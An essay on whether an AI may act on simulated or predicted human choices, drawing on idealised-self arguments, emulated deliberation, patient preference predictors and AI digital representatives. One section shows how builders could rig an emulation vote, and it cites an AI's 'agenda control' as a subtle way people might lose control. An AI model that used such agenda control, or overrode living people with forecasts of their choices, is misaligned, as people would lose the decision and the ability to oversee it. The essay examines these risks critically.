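People who want an AI to extrapolate human values usually assume there is a fact about where careful thought would lead. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that such a fact, even if it exists, could tell anyone what to value. He examines the view that something is valuable for a person if an idealised version of that person would value it, and imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines, for reasons the present Joe can't understand, and says that making a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith asks whether galaxy Joe is right or went wrong at some point while becoming so intelligent.

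Carlsmith needs to know which ways of improving a person can be trusted. He could use the method he favours now, but he may be torn between several, and his present favourite may be a mistake. He could use the method his improved self would favour, but then even brainwashing could pass the test. If someone brainwashed him into caring only about paperclips, he would approve of the brainwashing afterwards. He could add checks, such as having ten copies of himself think for 1,000 years while ten more review each step, but then he wonders why he shouldn't use 100 copies or a billion years. The AI's builders have no better reason for stopping at 1,000 people and 1,000 years.

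Carlsmith accepts that the different methods might converge, or at least agree about a lot. For example, none of his plausible improved selves would devote the world to eating bricks. Where the methods disagree, he thinks a person has to choose, and that the choice partly creates her values. He imagines a ghost of himself that can travel anywhere in space and time, copy itself, bring in other people and build a civilisation before reporting what it values. He would trust the ghost and its copies a great deal at first, and less as they became harder to understand. He could choose to follow them, but he would still have to make that choice himself. When a friend worried that his own ideal self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, Carlsmith replied that the friend could reject that self.

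The 1,000 emulations would be a ghost civilisation that someone had actually built. On Carlsmith's view, the living people would have good reason to consult it, but it would be up to them whether to follow it.

A defender can reply that emulations can choose too. If people partly create their values by choosing, an emulated woman can do so in subjective year 600 as well as anyone can. Carlsmith's argument is therefore a stronger objection to forecasting than to emulation, because nobody makes the choices in a forecast. But it also implies that the living woman, who has not made her emulation's choices, could choose differently without being mistaken. Christiano's chain of successors, in which each self approves the next, would limit how far anyone drifts in a single step, but in the computer only emulations would give that approval.

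Carlsmith admits that he cannot fully explain how a choice that is not held to any prior standard differs from an arbitrary one. If they don't differ, it is harder to see what the living people lose when somebody else chooses for them.

Queloz offers part of such an account in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* Facts about geography fit together, so anyone who knows that Paris is west of Prague can infer that Prague is east of Paris. An AI can use such connections to fill gaps in its knowledge. Queloz argues that values may not fit together like this. Honesty can be a sound reason for an action while kindness is a sound reason against it. If two maps contradict each other, an AI can conclude that at least one is wrong, but it can't conclude this when two values conflict.

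Somebody then has to judge which value matters more in the particular case. Queloz draws on the philosopher Ruth Chang's idea of a hard choice, in which neither option is better but the two are not exactly equal. A student choosing between philosophy and consulting may know every relevant fact and still be undecided. If the careers were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary in consulting would settle it, but often it doesn't. She has to work out what matters more to her, and may become clear about that only by deciding. Her choice isn't arbitrary, because she can give reasons for it, but someone else could reasonably choose the other career.

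Queloz also distinguishes two meanings of "What should I do?" The first is a question about what the relevant considerations recommend, which an adviser or an AI could answer. The second is the question that remains for the person who has to act, which only that person can answer. Someone who has resolved to do whatever an AI recommends must still decide when and how to do it.

This argument is hard to apply to the decision about sending ships to the stars, because the AI will send them or keep them at home. The living woman doesn't have to act, so she has no practical question left to answer. Queloz's argument is also aimed at language models that advise people, but an emulated woman makes her own judgements of importance, so she can answer the personal question for herself.

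His concluding thought applies better. He writes that what matters about a decision is sometimes that "it should be ours", not that it is the best one. If choosing between settling the stars and leaving them alone really is a hard choice, two faithful runs of the emulations could end differently without either being wrong. The verdict would then be an answer that some people reached, but the living people would not have been bound to reach it. Humanity has no single mind in which to weigh such a choice, so people may come closest to making it "ours" by publicly adopting the emulations' recommendation, for example by a vote.

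### Who picks the voters

Even if emulations can decide for humanity, the people who set up the computer can change the verdict without changing anyone's mind.

Builders could steer the result by choosing which sample to simulate. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* compares small deliberating groups to compressed images, which keep the main features of the public but blur some of the details. In a close vote, the lost detail can change the winner. Suppose that 52% of humanity would end up favouring "leave". A random sample of 1,000 people would still have about a 10% chance of containing a majority for "settle". Builders who wanted "settle" to win could draw 20 such samples, forecast the verdict of each, and scan only one that favoured it. They would have about an 87% chance of finding at least one, and could truthfully say that they had drawn it at random.

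The builders can also duplicate voters. Suppose 600 emulations favour leaving the stars alone and 400 favour settling them. If the builders make one copy each of 201 emulations that favour settling, shortly before the vote, settling wins by 601 to 600.

| | Leave | Settle |
|---|---|---|
| One emulation of each person | 600 | 400 |
| 201 settlers copied, one vote per emulation | 600 | 601 |
| 201 settlers copied, each pair sharing one vote | 600 | 400 |

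No emulation has changed its view, but the verdict is now "settle". Making each pair of copies share a vote restores the original result, and this works well for copies that are a minute old. If the builders had made the copies at the start of the debate, each member of a pair would have lived 1,000 years of their own, and half a vote would seem unfair. The extra copies would also have given the settlers about 50% more speakers throughout the debate. A strict rule of one emulation per person prevents these problems if somebody can enforce it against the builders. But the rule doesn't cover the living woman, who is also a successor of the person scanned, and if she and her emulation both vote, she too has been duplicated.

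Finally, the builders can choose the order of the votes when the options are, for example, to leave all the stars alone, settle only the nearest, or settle them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this problem with three voters, and the illustration also works with 1,000.

| Emulations | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 334 | Leave all | Nearest only | Settle all |
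| 333 | Nearest only | Settle all | Leave all |
| 333 | Settle all | Leave all | Nearest only |

"Leave all" beats "nearest only" by 667 to 333, and "nearest only" beats "settle all" by the same margin, but "settle all" beats "leave all" by 666 to 334. If the emulations vote on two options and then put the winner against the third, the option left out of the first vote always wins, so whoever sets the order can pick any of the three. The builders could also leave an option off the list. In RAND's interview, Boudreaux calls an AI's power to do this "agenda control" and considers it the most subtle way people might lose control, because they would never learn what was missing.

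The defender's best reply is that ordinary politics has these problems too. Politicians draw electoral boundaries, choose the wording of referendums and decide when to hold them, and most people still think elections can produce real decisions. Emulations may have an advantage, because outsiders could audit them. If the builders publish their rules in advance, draw the sample by public lottery and record every random number, an independent group can repeat the run exactly and check that it gives the same verdict, which nobody can do with an election. But each full check would put 1,000 people through another 1,000 simulated years.

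## Predicted choices in medicine and voting, and the role of prior authorisation

Suppose that before the scan on 1 January, the builders had asked everyone on Earth whether the emulations should decide about the stars, and a large majority had said yes. A critic could no longer object that nobody had asked the living people. This suggests a middle view, on which a predicted or simulated choice can carry a person's authority if she authorised its use and, where possible, can inspect and revoke it.

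The middle view separates authority from accuracy. Dworkin's buyer did not gain a right to the painting merely because its owner would have sold it if asked. An agent appointed by the owner could have sold it, and the sale would have been valid even if the owner would have held out for a higher price. Likewise, an authorised forecast would not have to be perfect. Accuracy still matters when people decide whether to give the authorisation, because a sensible person would not appoint an agent who usually gets their wishes wrong.

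In *Cognitive Digital Twins*, Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues (2026) argue that such permission, for models that simulate a particular person's thinking or act in her name, should cover a stated purpose. The person should be able to see how others use the model and to withdraw her permission. They also want separate permissions for collecting her data, modelling her mind, running simulations and acting as her proxy. In one example, a designer called Maya has a twin that drafts her emails but would need further authorisation to accept a contract for her. By this standard, a woman who agreed to a brain scan for medical research has not agreed to its use for any other purpose.

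Medicine and voting are good test cases for the middle view because researchers in both fields have proposed using predictions where people would normally choose for themselves.

### Deciding for patients who cannot decide

When a patient is unconscious and has left no instructions, doctors usually turn to a surrogate, often a close relative. Under the standard of substituted judgement, the surrogate tries to make the decision the patient would have made, regardless of the surrogate's own preference. The usual justification is that this respects the autonomy the patient had while she could still decide. The standard matters most when doctors can't choose on medical grounds alone, as when one treatment offers a longer life and another a more comfortable one.

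Surrogates find deciding for a patient stressful and often guess wrong about what the patient would want. Annette Rid and David Wendler therefore proposed a patient preference predictor, a program that would estimate a patient's treatment preferences from characteristics such as age, using survey data. Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised version in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024). It would be a language model further trained on the patient's emails, past treatment decisions and other records, to serve as a digital twin for medical choices.

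Researchers usually test surrogates and programs by describing hypothetical illnesses to people who can still answer and comparing their answers with the predictions. Human surrogates seldom get more than about 68% right, according to *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025), citing a 2006 review by David Shalowitz and colleagues.

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) presents the first patient preference predictor to use machine learning. Its developers used data on 1,811 people in the Swiss part of a European survey on ageing, including whether they would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. They trained each model on four fifths of the people and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until they had tested it on every fifth. One model used only demographics, another used data typical of health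 records, and a third added more detailed information about the person's preferences. All three predicted people's answers better than their partners did, with an average accuracy of up to 70.6%.

A language model has done about as well. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, GPT-4 used some of a person's choices between treatments to predict others with about 70% accuracy. In an experiment that varied the number of examples, accuracy rose from 53% with five to 64% with ten, then levelled off.

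Only the Swiss study compared a program and human surrogates on the same people, so the other figures don't show which method is most accurate. Accuracy near 70% is also hard to interpret unless we know how many people give the most common answer. If 65% of patients wanted resuscitation, a program that always predicted "yes" would be right 65% of the time. GPT-4 was more accurate when the treatments differed more obviously, but families probably need the least help in those cases.

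All these tests use people who can still say what they want. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, acknowledge that nobody can properly check a prediction about a patient who can't. She may die, or she may recover but give a different answer than she would have before, because her illness has changed her. The AI's builders would have the same difficulty if they asked living people after the event whether the forecast about the stars had been right, because those people would have spent years living with the result.

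### Whether a correct prediction respects the patient

Critics of the original predictor said it used the wrong kind of data. It might use a woman's postcode to help predict that she would refuse a ventilator, although she would never consider her postcode a reason to refuse anything. The critics thought that acting on even a correct prediction would fail to respect her as someone with reasons of her own.

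Defenders reply that the program uses the postcode as evidence of what she wants, not as her reason for wanting it. The treatment affects her life in the same way whichever clues led the doctors to it. If her husband could win a million dollars on a quiz show by guessing her medical choices, she would presumably want him to use any clue that worked. She might still ask her doctors to ignore her postcode, which would give them a reason to do so. But on the defenders' account, they would be respecting a wish about procedure, and might have to accept a greater risk of giving her the wrong treatment.

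This reply is strong for a patient who mainly wants the right treatment, but weaker for the decision about the stars, because people may care as much about who makes that decision as about its outcome.

Earp and colleagues designed the personalised predictor partly to meet the critics' objection, since it would draw on patients' own words. It could also point to their reasons. Earp and colleagues imagine a model that predicts that a man would not want to be kept alive if he could no longer communicate with his family, citing a 1990 email in which he said so after a friend's father had a stroke. The family can read the email and judge how much it should count.

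But if the email exists, the family may not need the prediction. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, turns this thought into a dilemma:

- **The patient's records contain relevant evidence of what she values.** People can then read it for themselves. Training a model on it hides who she was talking to, when, and whether she was joking.
- **The records contain no such evidence.** The model then falls back on patterns in the general population, which was the fault of the original predictor, but it answers in the patient's own style and so seems to know more than it does.

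Marchegiani would instead build a "patient preference retriever", which searches the records for relevant statements and shows them word for word, with their dates and contexts. The family and doctors would interpret them.

The dilemma is persuasive when the patient once said something close to an answer. Often, though, the evidence consists of many small hints, such as a remark about a grandmother's last months, a refused operation and a lifelong dislike of depending on others. Park and colleagues' interviews likewise contained hints about many more survey answers than the interviewees stated outright. A retriever can find such hints, but somebody still has to combine them, and the accuracy figures for surrogates suggest that relatives are not especially good at that. A model that helped with those inferences would be neither unnecessary nor unhelpful, provided it also showed the family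 its evidence.

The AI with the 1,000 scans would be in a worse position than the family, because no record of the 1,000 people comes close to an answer reached after 1,000 years of argument.

### Whether respect for autonomy is the right justification

The bioethicist Marco Annoni accepts substituted judgement but rejects its usual justification, respect for autonomy. Huang and Cong describe his main example in *Ethical consideration of the limitation of substitute judgement and AI preference predictors*. A doctor tricks a patient into taking a placebo, and it has just the effect the patient wanted, but the doctor has not respected her autonomy. Annoni rejects the justification because he concludes from such cases that acting on someone's preferences is not the same as respecting her autonomy.

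Earp and colleagues defend the standard account in a commentary on Annoni's article. They maintain that the preferences a patient had when she last had capacity should carry at least some weight, and that giving them this weight respects her former autonomy.

The placebo example shows that satisfying a preference is not enough to respect someone's autonomy. It doesn't show that preferences are irrelevant to the autonomy of a patient who can't be consulted, because the doctor's fault was to deceive a woman who could have been consulted. A surrogate deciding for an unconscious patient isn't bypassing someone who could answer. The example is therefore a stronger objection to an AI that acts on a forecast of humanity's decision than to a surrogate, since living people, like the placebo patient, can be asked.

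Huang and Cong add a distinction from the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock that is close to Enoch's. Making one's own decisions is useful because people are usually the best judges of their own interests, but it also has value in itself, which even an accurate predictor can't supply.

An unconscious patient has already lost that second value, whoever decides. Daus (2025), in *Personalized patient preference predictors, being-towards-death and human autonomy*, argues that the predictor could still weaken people's autonomy, which for him includes working out which of their preferences are worth having. He thinks facing death helps people do this because it reminds them that their lives are finite. If an AI will settle the question, both patients and their surrogates may avoid facing death.

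Much of that harm would come before the illness, when healthy people decide not to think about dying because a program will predict what they want. Similarly, on a larger scale, people who expect emulations to work out what humanity values may stop trying to work it out themselves, and would then be less able to judge the emulations' answer. Whether this happens will depend partly on how these systems are designed. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes a "patient co-pilot" under development at the National University of Singapore, which takes people through scenarios to learn how they rank things like comfort, independence and a longer life. Someone who uses it has to think about her death, and may understand her priorities better afterwards.

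Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* suggests that surrogates and clinicians might become morally or even legally obliged to follow an accurate predictor, since people might regard it as the best possible form of substituted judgement. A family that believed the prediction was wrong, or bad for the patient, would then find it hard to go against it.

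### Approving an answer and approving a method

Patients can prevent some of these problems by deciding in advance. Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style, two of the commentators whom Earp and colleagues discuss, suggest that the personalised predictor could draft an advance directive while the patient is still well. She would then correct and approve it. If she later lost capacity, her doctors would follow her own instructions, so the quality of the prediction would no longer matter much.

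A patient could also approve the method without seeing its answers, by agreeing that doctors may consult the predictor about any illness she develops. She then takes the risk that it will be wrong, and she may want to limit its influence. In a survey about the original predictor, 54% of patients said that if it made surrogates more accurate, they would want their families to receive the prediction. A further 18% would want doctors to follow it unless the family objected, and only 7% would want doctors to follow it even if the family objected.

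Approving an answer confers more authority than approving a method, because the patient knows what she is agreeing to. On 1 January, the 1,000 people can approve only the method, because their emulations are run to find an answer that nobody yet knows.

### Representatives that reach the same outcome

Voting differs from surrogate medicine because the people whose choices a program predicts are usually able to choose. Some of them are busy, or face more questions than anyone could study. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, define a good digital representative for such people by its effect on the result. It does not have to say what the person would have said, provided that the group ends up with an equally good outcome for everyone. Their measure of how far a set of representatives falls short is

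R = max L(E[Q(ω) | real people], E[Q(ω) | representatives])

Here ω is the group's decision, Q(ω) lists how much each participant values it, E is the average over the decisions that might result, and L measures how far apart the two averages are. The maximum is over the decision procedures and valuations under consideration, so R is the worst-case gap, and zero is a perfect score.

An exact copy of a person's behaviour always scores zero, but a simpler representative can too. If the procedure ignores tone and phrasing, a representative can get both wrong without affecting the result. But being nearly right at each step may not be enough, because small errors can build up over the discussion. Coarse-graining involves the same trade-off.

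Jarrett and colleagues tested the idea on discussions of British political questions in groups of three to five people. Participants wrote their opinions, an AI mediator drafted a group statement, the participants criticised it, and the mediator revised it. The researchers trained language models to write the criticisms, then tested them on people and questions that were not in the training data. They used another model to estimate how acceptable the final statements were to the participants, instead of asking them. By this estimate, the statements produced with the trained models were about as acceptable as the originals, even when models wrote every criticism.

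The experiment also shows a weakness in judging representatives by outcomes. When models replaced only one person's criticism, the final statements differed little between well-trained and untrained representatives, according to a model that compared them. Jarrett and colleagues think this was because the mediator's statements tend not to reflect outlying criticisms. Similarly, if 600 people vote to leave the stars alone and 400 vote to settle them, replacing one voter with a coin toss can't change the winner, so the coin is a perfect representative when judged by the outcome of that election. The formal measure can distinguish the coin from the voter if it also covers a procedure in which that person's vote is decisive. But the coin has no authority to vote for anyone, so matching the outcome can't be what gives a representative its authority. Jarrett and colleagues say that they train representatives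 for simulation and do not advocate using them as substitutes for human accountability.

### Agents that people can correct

*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) presents a public website that comes closer to the middle view. Each user has an AI agent that interviews her, keeps notes on her views and joins debates while she is away. The agents write opinions for their users, propose statements that the whole group might accept, and rank one another's proposals. A voting rule that compares the proposals in pairs picks the winner. The user can read everything her agent has written, and if she edits or withdraws any of it, the site recalculates the result. A weekly email shows her the contribution most likely to have misrepresented her.

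So the users have authorised their agents and can inspect and overrule them, but of 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion through the site, only eight had ever revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied, or may never have looked. Low and colleagues have some evidence that satisfaction does not fully explain this. Opinions that agents wrote on their own had an average similarity of 0.745, compared with 0.649 for opinions written after an interview on the topic (higher numbers mean more similar texts). In one debate, 36 of 54 agents began with the same few words. Longer notes about a user did not make her agent's opinions more distinctive. The interview figure comes from only 33 opinions, and people who agree will write similar things, but the pattern suggests that the opinions agents gave in their users' names partly reflected the language model rather than the users.

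Corrections also have a limited effect. If a user finds a mistake and her agent updates its notes, the agent's future opinions will change, but she has to find and revise its opinions in earlier debates one by one. An edited opinion also doesn't show whether the user was correcting her agent or had changed her mind.

Changing people's minds is one of the main purposes of deliberation, and Low and colleagues ask whether delegating deliberation to agents loses this benefit. A user might be persuaded by reading the winning statement, but she would miss most of the arguments her agent receives. An agent that tried to update its position on her behalf would have to predict how she would change her mind, the task on which digital twins have done worst.

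### When simulation replaces participation

Bonagiri and colleagues call the wider danger "simulation without participation". In their example, a clinic tests possible treatments for Diego, a patient with depression, on a model of him before trying them on him. Diego says that involving his family would do harm, while the model predicts that it would help. If the therapist treats his disagreement as a symptom, the model has displaced him as the authority on his own life. A government could displace a whole community in the same way by announcing that its simulated residents had accepted a policy, since simulating residents would be quicker and cheaper than asking the real ones. Bonagiri and colleagues conclude that simulated publics should supplement participation, not replace it.

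The case for simulating people is stronger when they would otherwise have no influence. *Generative AI voting* (2024) simulated more than 50,000 voters for 363 elections and used them to stand in for people who abstained. Pournaras (2025) reviews the results in *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience*. Simulated votes helped recover the outcome that full turnout would have produced, and they worked better for people who were likely to abstain than for voters in general. He takes this to suggest that participation is irreplaceable.

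Errors in the simulated votes could easily change the winners under the usual voting rule, which funds the most popular projects first. They mattered much less under equal shares, a rule that gives every voter an equal part of the budget to spend on projects she supports. The AI could use this idea if people were willing to divide the stars, leaving most systems wild and settling some. It would not help if many people believed that settling even one was wrong.

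### What carries over to humanity

Acting on a prediction doesn't take a decision away from an unconscious patient, because she can't make it. But an AI that decides about the stars by predicting what living people would choose takes the decision away from people who can make it themselves. The argument for substituted judgement is therefore much weaker in the case of the stars, even if the AI predicts far better than any surrogate.

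The argument regains some force when people can't decide in time. If a rival would reach the star systems within a week, humanity would be in something like the patient's position. People could authorise the AI in advance to act on a forecast in such an emergency, but only to keep the systems available until they had decided.

Substituted judgement relies on the values a patient held when she could last decide, so it doesn't apply to future generations, even though they can't be asked either and will have to live with the result. People who do not exist yet have never held any values. An AI can guess what they will value, but they have made no earlier choices for it to honour.

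Another difference is that a patient authorises decisions only about her own body, and her neighbours can't consent to surgery for her by voting for it. Habermolt's users also sign up individually. A decision about the stars would bind people who had refused to authorise the emulations, as well as children too young to authorise anything. Political communities let majorities bind minorities, but the minority can usually campaign to reverse the decision later, whereas ships that had already left could not be brought back.

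Even a woman who willingly signed on 1 January might not have authorised the verdict that emerged. People who appoint an attorney to manage their affairs also give open-ended permission, but they broadly understand the matters the attorney handles and can dismiss her while they still have capacity. The woman would be agreeing to accept the conclusions of someone 1,000 years older than her, on grounds that might make no sense to her. Bonagiri and colleagues recommend retiring a model once it no longer matches the person. An emulation in subjective year 900 would certainly not match the living woman, but it was supposed to change, and she would have no easy way to tell whether it had grown wiser or merely drifted.

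She would also need to follow the debate to revoke her permission sensibly. If each emulation spoke 10,000 words a day for 1,000 years, the transcript would contain about 3.65 trillion words. One person reading eight hours a day at 250 words a minute would need about 83,000 years to finish it. A million readers could divide the work and finish in about a month, but each would depend on summaries by the others or by an AI.

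The builders could ask the living people to renew their permission at intervals. At a thousand times normal speed, a subjective century takes about 36 days, so voting after each one would mean ten votes during the year. These votes would limit how far the emulations could go without outside support, though voters might pay as little attention as most of Habermolt's users. A recent renewal might be enough authority for steps that people could undo, such as sending a probe to look at a nearby system.

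Sending settlers is different because people could not revoke their permission after discovering it was a mistake. The safest rule would require the living people to vote again after the emulations had announced and explained their verdict. The emulations would then have the same role as the predictor that drafts an advance directive, and the living people, like the patient, would be approving an answer they had seen.
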